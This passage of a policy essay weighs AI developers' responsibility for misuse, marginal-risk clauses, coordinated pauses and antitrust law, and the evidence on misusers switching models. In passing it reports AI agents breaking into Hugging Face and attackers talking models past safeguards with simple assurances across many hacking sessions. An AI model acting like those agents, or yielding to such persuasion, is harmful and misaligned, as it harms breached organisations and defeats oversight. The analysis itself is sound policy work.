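Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard's 1939 campaign failed but created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. That system later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The war also did much to bring this about. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Because of Szilard's campaign, some physicists had already worked out how a system could operate by the time physicists changed their minds.

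The people who set this precedent couldn't control what it led to. They thought the secrecy would be temporary, and even military planners expected to lift most of it soon after the war, but Wellerstein notes that much of it became permanent.

### When the time goes to waste

Delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. In the example above, a four-month delay averts 31% or 75% of the harm because defenders start when the leader announces its model. If they start only when a rival releases one, the delay postpones the harm by four months but averts none of it. Governments can be slow even after a clear warning. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to fission in 1939, but Ord describes the American programme as stuck for three years in a badly run committee, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

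Some defences also take longer to put in place than one leading company is likely to take to catch up with another. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine or a law on DNA screening can take years. For some threats there may be no good defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable biology model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Toner admits that she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control.

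A precedent does not bind anyone. Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent even after the first French paper, reasoning that Joliot-Curie would have to join eventually because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. Columbia gave up within weeks, so nobody found out whether he was right. Rivals can also draw the opposite lesson from restraint. If a developer holds a model back and loses customers, and a competitor then releases an unguarded equivalent, other companies can cite that example when they decide not to wait.

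## The case that a developer answers for its own model whatever rivals do

Every argument so far depends on what rivals will do. Some people think that is irrelevant, and that a developer answers for what its own model does even if a rival's model would have done the same. On this view, "someone else would have done it" is no defence, even when it is true. Philosophers debated this excuse long before it was applied to AI, and judges have considered a similar one in asbestos cases.

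### The weapons scientist's excuse

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he refused. But a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since someone else would take those jobs too.

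Glover thinks that asking what would happen if everybody did it fails to answer the argument, because the result depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if every scientist took such a job only when an equally able one would otherwise take it, the world would end up with the same weapons as before.

He thinks it is more promising to look for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses may do something useful instead, can criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite, and makes the work slightly less respectable. These effects are often enough to defeat the excuse, though perhaps not for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter much more, and a leading AI company is closer to Russell's position than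 to the obscure scientist's.

Glover also warns against treating small harms as no harm. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice one missing bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a company whose model makes fraud slightly easier everywhere can't count its share of the harm as zero.

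This reasoning works for harm that comes in degrees, but not for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a particular attack that a rival's model would have made possible anyway. In such cases Glover accepts the excuse, as long as side effects don't outweigh it. At the end of his essay, he adds that people who accept it should sometimes avoid saying so in print.

### George and the man who would replace him

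Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, imagined a similar case in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The argument for George taking the job has the same structure as Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, which is that a careful developer should do the work so that careless ones don't set the pace.

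Williams rejects the conclusion that George should take the job. He defends the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what other people do. Consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, makes George as responsible for weapons he could have stopped the other man from building as for weapons he builds himself. Williams objects that this reduces George to a channel between other people's plans and the best available result, and treats his deepest convictions as just one more consideration.

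Williams allows that a person may sometimes do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller named Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim probably should, but not simply because nineteen lives outweigh one.

The argument about convictions fits an engineer who refuses to work on a model better than it fits a company. A company's board can vote to change its purpose, and it is hard to see what the company would lose that resembles George's integrity. The claim about responsibility does apply to companies. A company that releases a model is responsible for that choice, even if another company would probably have made the same one.

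### What clean hands can cost

Glover finds this view too comfortable. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who follows the principle avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but other people will probably suffer as a result. If George refuses on grounds of conscience and the other man finishes a weapon a year sooner, the refusal does not help the weapon's victims.

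Glover suggests that people often resist this conclusion because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire his horror of killing and still think he had chosen wrongly. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read Williams and decided to preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives. Glover also notes that the principle relies on the disputed belief that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen.

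An AI developer could leave people less safe by worrying too much about its own share of the blame. Suppose it has a model that finds flaws in software, and it refuses to let anyone use the model because it doesn't want to be partly responsible for an attack. Four months later, criminals use a rival's model to break into hospitals through flaws that the hospitals could have fixed with early access to the first model. The first developer's model wasn't used in the attacks, but patients would have been safer if the developer had shared it with the hospitals.

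The reply is strongest when the facts are as clear as they are for Jim, who knows what the captain will do and gains nothing by shooting. A developer has to guess what its rivals will do, and it makes money if it concludes that it may as well release. These differences are good reasons to demand better evidence from the developer than from Jim, but they don't justify a refusal that plainly makes things worse.

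### When either shot would have been enough

Asking whether the harm would have happened anyway can leave nobody responsible. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. If one of them had held fire, the other's shot would still have killed him, so this test clears both of them, although together they killed him. Two developers that release equally dangerous models could each argue in the same way that the other's release would have caused the harm anyway.

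Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming everyone in the world, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but not Fred Astaire, his example of an innocent bystander.

Parfit also imagined a man who is tricked into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, somebody else kills him painlessly. If the killer would have done this even without the poison, Parfit blames both the killer and the poisoner. In another version, the killer is saving someone else, which unavoidably kills the man, and does so only because the man is already dying. Parfit then blames only the poisoner, because without the poison the man would have lived.

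This gives some support to a marginal-risk clause, if the company uses it narrowly. A company resembles the person who saves a life if it would otherwise have kept its safeguards, lowers them only after a rival's release has made the harm certain, and does a lot of good by lowering them. A company that was going to release an unguarded model anyway is more like the other killer, even if a rival released one first. Outsiders would struggle to tell these companies apart, and a rival's release seldom makes an attack certain.

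Parfit later abandoned the idea that people need to consider what they do together. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and held that each person should choose the act with the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else.

Uncertainty makes this view stricter than it sounds. Suppose that any one unguarded model would let a terrorist kill 1,000 people, and that each of two developers is 90% sure the other will release one. Each developer's release then adds a 10% chance of the attack, or 100 expected deaths, which is ample reason not to release it. But if both release, 1,000 people die, while the two developers' added expected deaths total only 200. The surer each developer is that the other will release, the less this calculation counts against either of them, and if both were certain, the total would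 be zero.

*Reasons and Persons* therefore still explains better than the later draft why both would be to blame. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later reply to Parfit, instead bases right and wrong in such cases on what people intend. By that standard, the two gunmen clearly acted wrongly, but AI developers would presumably be judged more leniently because they don't intend anyone to build a weapon.

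### Five mines and one worker

Courts face the same difficulty. English law normally requires an injured person to show that the harm would probably not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Under that rule, which the House of Lords restated in *Barker v Corus UK Ltd* (2006), it is not enough to show that the defendant made the harm more likely.

Williams and colleagues, the GovAI researchers, use asbestos to show how this "but for" test can fail. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had provided protection, because exposure at the other four was enough to cause the disease. Courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable. The researchers think AI companies could face similar claims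 when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example by producing fake intimate images.

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). It joined the claims of three men who had developed mesothelioma after being exposed to asbestos in more than one workplace. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the Court of Appeal, applying the "but for" test, had decided that none of the men could recover anything. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* quotes Lord Bingham as saying that a ruling for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law". According to CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*, the judges admitted that their solution involved rough justice but thought it the least unjust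 outcome.

*Fairchild* solves a slightly different problem from the one in GovAI's example. The three men couldn't prove who had caused the disease, whereas the five mines can prove that no single mine was necessary. English judges have also kept the exception narrow. According to New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008), one condition is that it is scientifically impossible to prove exactly how the injury happened. After an AI-assisted attack, though, saved conversations might show which model helped. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere, and *Fairchild* doesn't settle whether that argument should succeed.

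English law on how much each party should pay has also changed. In *Barker*, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma the same year. Under the current rule, as the UK Supreme Court has since described it, anyone who wrongfully exposes the victim to enough asbestos to materially increase the risk is "jointly and severally" liable, which means the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case that reached the Court of Appeal, the trial judge made each defendant pay in proportion to the risk it had added. If the five mines had exposed the worker equally, each would owe either the full amount or a fifth of it, depending on the rule, and none could avoid liability because the other four had also exposed the worker.

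Such a rule can also prevent harm. Under the "but for" test, a mine that expects the others to be careless saves no money on damages by protecting the worker. If every careless mine is liable, each has a reason to take precautions, and once four do, the worker stays healthy. But the rule works only on companies that a court can reach, so it would have little effect on an anonymous group that publishes an open-weight model.

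Claimants still have to show fault under all of these rulings. The employers in *Fairchild* had breached their duty to protect the men from a known danger. Someone suing an AI company would also have to show that it had been careless, and the company might cite its rivals' weaker safeguards as evidence of normal industry practice. But an entire industry can be careless, as the asbestos cases show.

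### A risk the company has already described

A company that has made a precautionary designation may find it harder to defend itself later, because the designation would be evidence that it knew of the risk. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognises a risk, adds safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor, it can hardly call the resulting harm "unforeseeable".

The marginal-risk clauses could make this worse for the companies. The acknowledgements that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in their clauses would have put on record that the company knew about the danger when it lowered its safeguards. This gives a company that has designated a model a good reason to keep the protections in place, but it also gives a less careful company a reason not to investigate, or not to write down what it finds.

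### Why a rival's crashes excuse no airline

Williams and colleagues' aviation comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because a terrorist can choose the least guarded AI model. Airport security is a closer match for misuse, since a hijacker can also choose the airline with the weakest checks, and may kill people on the ground who never chose any airline. Even so, it would be absurd for the other airlines to stop searching passengers. Their searches stop hijackers who don't know where security is weakest or can't easily go there, and an airline that stopped searching would be to blame if someone hijacked its plane.

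But aviation regulators can also ground careless airlines, so careful ones rarely have to ask whether their precautions are pointless, whereas AI developers often do.

### Being blameless and reducing harm

A developer that accepts responsibility for its own model still has to decide what to do. It could release the model with strong filters, delay it for a year, or leave the industry. Each might protect it from blame, but they could lead to very different amounts of harm. If it leaves, nobody can hold it responsible for the next attack, but its departure may make an attack more likely if its safety research had been making rivals' models safer.

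Liability also comes too late for the largest harms. A court can order a company to compensate a patient who followed dangerous medical advice, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and compensation wouldn't bring back the dead. For harms on that scale, a developer needs to know which policy makes them least likely, and that depends partly on what its rivals do.

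## The case for restraint that binds all leading developers at once

Most objections to holding a model back assume that rivals will keep going. If every leading developer slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, and people seeking to misuse a model could not switch to an equivalent without safeguards. During 2026 the largest American companies moved towards this idea, though they disagreed about who should make the restraint binding.

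### From a conditional promise to an outline for a law

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI was speeding up AI research so much that the world should have the option to slow or pause it. The company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals did the same and could prove it. This commitment depends on whether rivals have slowed down, whereas the promises in Appendix A of the company's safety policy depend on how good rivals' safety measures are.

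Under Anthropic's conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

OpenAI had set out a different view the day before, writing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. To establish when a company must stop, those rules would have to specify how to measure a model's abilities, where to set thresholds and who does the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of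 Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals from that season, found that they gave far less detail on these points than on how federal law would override state law.

In July, staff at both companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

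OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed it, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing, which matters because the plan is meant to include every leading developer.

Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

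- Each leading company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can confirm it is keeping its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei warned that, for the second, some kinds of agreement between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

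By late November, Amodei wanted most of this in legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. As a "speed limit", companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could make the wait much longer. A company could presumably sell the new model in the meantime, and its researchers could go on using older ones. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor and no human understands the result.

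### How a condition changes the game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The table below gives invented payoffs for two developers, with A's first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

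| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when both would have gotten 3 by holding back.

Promising to restrain changes nothing, because each company would still gain by breaking its word. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extinction risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it and no developer paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

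Now suppose each company can agree to hold back only if the other does too. The slowdown is meant to last twelve months, and inspectors need three months to catch a company that cheats. During those three months, the cheat gets 4, the payoff for racing alone, and the other company gets 0. The other company then starts racing too, and both get 1 for the remaining nine months. Averaged over the year, the cheat gets 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, and the company it deceived gets 0.75.

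| | B restrains on condition | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains on condition | 3, 3 | 0.75, 1.75 |
| A races | 1.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

A company that cheats while its partner keeps the agreement now gets 1.75, compared with 3 if it keeps the agreement too. Joint restraint has become stable, because neither company gains by abandoning it. With these payoffs, it stays stable as long as inspectors catch cheating within eight months.

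Joint racing is stable too, since a company that restrains while its rival races gets 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. Each company therefore still needs some confidence that the other will restrain, and how much depends on how long the inspectors take. If they take three months, A should restrain whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will, but if they take six months, the chance must be more than one in two.

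The example assumes, generously, that a cheat loses its advantage as soon as it is caught. Anthropic, however, warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". If AI is speeding up AI research, three months of secret development could put a company well ahead. If the cheat gets 3 instead of 1 for each of the remaining nine months, its average rises to 3.25, and cheating is again the better choice.

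In that case, the threat of a renewed race no longer deters anyone, so somebody has to take the gains away, for example by banning the company from using or selling whatever it built in secret. Any penalty worth more than 0.25 would be enough. Governments can punish a company this way, which other companies can't easily do. This is a better argument for OpenAI's position than the one about democracy, at least for anyone who mainly wants the slowdown to hold.

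### What inspectors would need to see

Anthropic admits that checking compliance would be hard. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and they use chips that companies also need for ordinary business. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, since the treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. But it adds that such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

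Compliance is easier to check when a company cooperates. An evaluator with an employee's access could see what the computers are doing and talk to the people running them. The waiting period might still be hard to police, because the evaluator would have to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable and whether staff had used it for one kind of research rather than another. A complete halt to training would be simpler to check, though far more expensive.

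Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

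### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Two companies that agreed to the conditional restraint in the second table might be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing the justification, and a deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, a deal between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

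Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares the legal risk of several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest. Having each company sign separately with the same auditor falls in between, since one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

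Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties make joint restraint stable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. A plan that is more likely to work therefore tends to carry more legal risk.

Safety may not be an excuse either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a group of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

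In early September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify, which is close to the kind of agreement Felstead considers most dangerous for them. Amodei published his plan shortly afterwards. By 21 September, a lawsuit was accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies had by then said a great deal in public about wanting to coordinate, but those statements don't show that they had done so.

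AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. State attorneys general have also opposed special exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose structured safety talks instead.

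Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competition. Many would still welcome official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter could make it legally safer to share test results or agree on methods, but it would help less with a full pause because customers and states could still sue.

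If a statute ordered every developer to stop at a given threshold, the companies would need no agreement with each other, and obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The statute could also provide for inspectors and penalties. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

It has become somewhat more likely since he wrote in June. In late July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces the bill's origins to a 269-page draft. In January, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). But any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation, according to Londono (2026) in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

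### Whether the rules would protect the companies that want them

David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had voiced a similar suspicion in September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

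This suspicion is reasonable, and it fits some of the proposals better than others. An exemption that let the leaders agree on how fast to go could save each of them billions in computing costs, and they could call any convenient delay a safety measure. Mandatory testing could also burden a newcomer more than a company with thousands of staff. The waiting period, however, applies only to a company that has built a much stronger model, so it restricts the leaders most and gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

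Amodei has also declined some of what a company seeking protection would want. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. These concessions don't prove that his motives are pure, but they make the outline less useful for protecting a company. Congress could keep both while refusing the exemption.

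### Why the companies don't just stop

Sacks also has a simpler objection, that the leading companies could slow down on their own. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the companies to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier", and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*). In June he had summed up Anthropic's position as "you want the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, told the same outlet that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days before.

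Sacks is right that no law forbids one company from slowing down. But "you guys" refers to several companies, and they can act together only by making the kind of agreement that the Sherman Act may prohibit. If each has to decide alone, they are in the situation shown in the first table. Anthropic itself says that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

Marcus's complaint is harder to dismiss. A promise to stop if everyone else verifiably stops requires nothing of a company until verification is possible. Outsiders can reasonably ask what the company is doing to bring that condition about, and what it is doing in the meantime. Anthropic has taken some steps, including its evaluators, its six-week delay and its 14-day trial of the waiting period, but the delays are short. Lifland's team estimates that the six-week delay to the main training run would put off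 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the team's model slightly understates the effect.

Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, suggested that the leading company could act alone by letting everyone else use its best model while not using it for its own frontier AI research. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reasons that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That isn't quite true, because a rival could use the model to overtake the leader and advance the frontier again. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He argues that Anthropic did the opposite by keeping its best model for its own research while restricting what others could do with it, and that this looks odd in a company asking for a brake on AI development.

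Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the July letter "softpedaling". He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

### A slowdown that stops at the border

An American law would bind American companies, but Chinese developers already make models near the frontier. If they kept going, much of the danger would come from their models instead, and in time they would take the lead. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* therefore argues that any practical plan needs a policy on China, and finds two in the AI safety literature: hold Chinese development back, or make a deal. Amodei's September essay combines elements of both, as he would seek a deal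 while tightening controls on chips and on copying American models.

Lifland thinks this gets the emphasis wrong. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. His team modelled the 60-to-90-day wait, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these are the middle values of very wide ranges.

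Amodei estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could probably delay by at most five months without China and still stay ahead. Lifland considers a delay that short inadequate. Amodei has more faith in what an extra year or two could achieve. Much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, which no treaty or statute can settle.

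Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed. In the payoff tables, this means accepting the 0 for a while in the hope of reaching the 3. Amodei rejects a pause because an authoritarian state might use the time to get ahead.

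Governments have taken a modest step toward the trust that either plan would need. The White House announced in September that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Each side could use the hotline to tell the other about an accident, but not to detect a training run that the other was hiding.

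## Whether total risk stays the same when a second unprotected model appears

A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker assumes that a second unprotected model adds almost nothing to the danger from the first. If so, keeping the safeguards would mostly have wasted money, but if not, the company has increased the danger without realizing it. Some evidence now exists about how people misuse AI when they have several models to choose from, but nearly all of it concerns hacking, fraud and propaganda. Hardly any concerns biological weapons, the reason for most of the precautionary designations so far.

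### Three judgements that all have to be right

Williams and colleagues divide the company's reasoning into three judgements it has to make: that the rival's model is past the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The dangerous mistake is to overestimate how dangerous the rival's model is. A company that makes precautionary designations is especially prone to this, because it is used to treating a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out. That habit leads to stronger safeguards when the company assesses its own model, but gives it an excuse for weaker ones when it assesses a rival's. To be cautious in both cases, the company would have to demand much better evidence that a rival's model is dangerous than that its own is.

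Even good evidence can leave it unclear whether a rival model has caught up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January. In that evaluation, Kimi was competitive with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Although anyone could download and test Kimi, whether it had caught up depends on which of these abilities the threshold is based on.

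In judging whether a rival's model is unprotected, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate its safeguards. Two companies can protect their models equally well with different techniques, so a missing filter doesn't prove that a model is unprotected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

Safeguards may be weaker than a company thinks. Cisco's security researchers collected logs that attackers' AI tools had left on their computers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that safeguards did little on any of the platforms and that most attackers overcame them with simple assurances. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

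This could be taken as a different argument for lowering safeguards, since removing a filter that stops nobody adds no risk. But hacking requests are unusually hard to filter. Uren notes that a criminal's request can look just like one from a security tester whose client has agreed to the attack. Requests for help with biological weapons are easier to filter, because far fewer people have a good reason to make them. So a company shouldn't assume that its biology filters are as ineffective as its hacking filters.

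For the third judgement, the company needs to know how much extra risk counts as meaningful. OpenAI's clause uses "meaningfully" and Anthropic's old one used "small", but neither clause gives a figure. The company also has to work out which safeguards it could relax, and how far, before the total risk rose by that much.

If a company had an 80% chance of getting each judgement right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Having several rivals makes a mistake more likely, because one rival that seems careless is enough to give the company an excuse. If it has five rivals, all of them careful, and a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one of them careless, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one excuse. Williams and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to bias the judgements, which would make the company more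 likely to find an excuse.

### Whether misusers know of the weaker model and can switch to it

When the danger is misuse, Williams and colleagues set three conditions for the total risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable:

- Misusers know about the rival's weakly guarded model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

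They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

Misusers may try the most famous model first. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, relays a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Mentions don't measure use, and some are presumably complaints about refusals. But if misusers do go to ChatGPT first, weakening its safeguards would help people who might never have found a permissive alternative.

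Permissive models exist. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, calls them new building blocks for cybercrime. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and the researchers had to develop an automated technique to find uncensored ones in large numbers, partly by tracing their links to versions already known. But a criminal needs only one that works, and can learn its name on a forum. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, based on more than 22 million illicit posts from the first half of 2026, concludes that criminals now commonly have access to open-source AI. The condition that misusers know about weaker models probably holds for active members of such forums, but is much less certain for a lone extremist.

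Some models are harder for a misuser to switch to than others, but moving from one company's website to another's is easy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives an example of how people "hop between models". OpenAI banned the operators of a propaganda campaign in 2024, and a campaign that Anthropic shut down the next year was linked to the same people.

Running a model privately takes more effort. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found estimates on crime forums that an unrestricted private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train. One seller of hacking tools had decided that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". The estimated cost would put off a petty fraudster but not an intelligence service. Someone content with an ordinary open-weight model, without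 extra training, would presumably pay much less.

### What misusers have chosen so far

Many people who misuse AI keep using models with safeguards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these users had asked for help writing malware. The count includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify what the user did, so the full number is higher.

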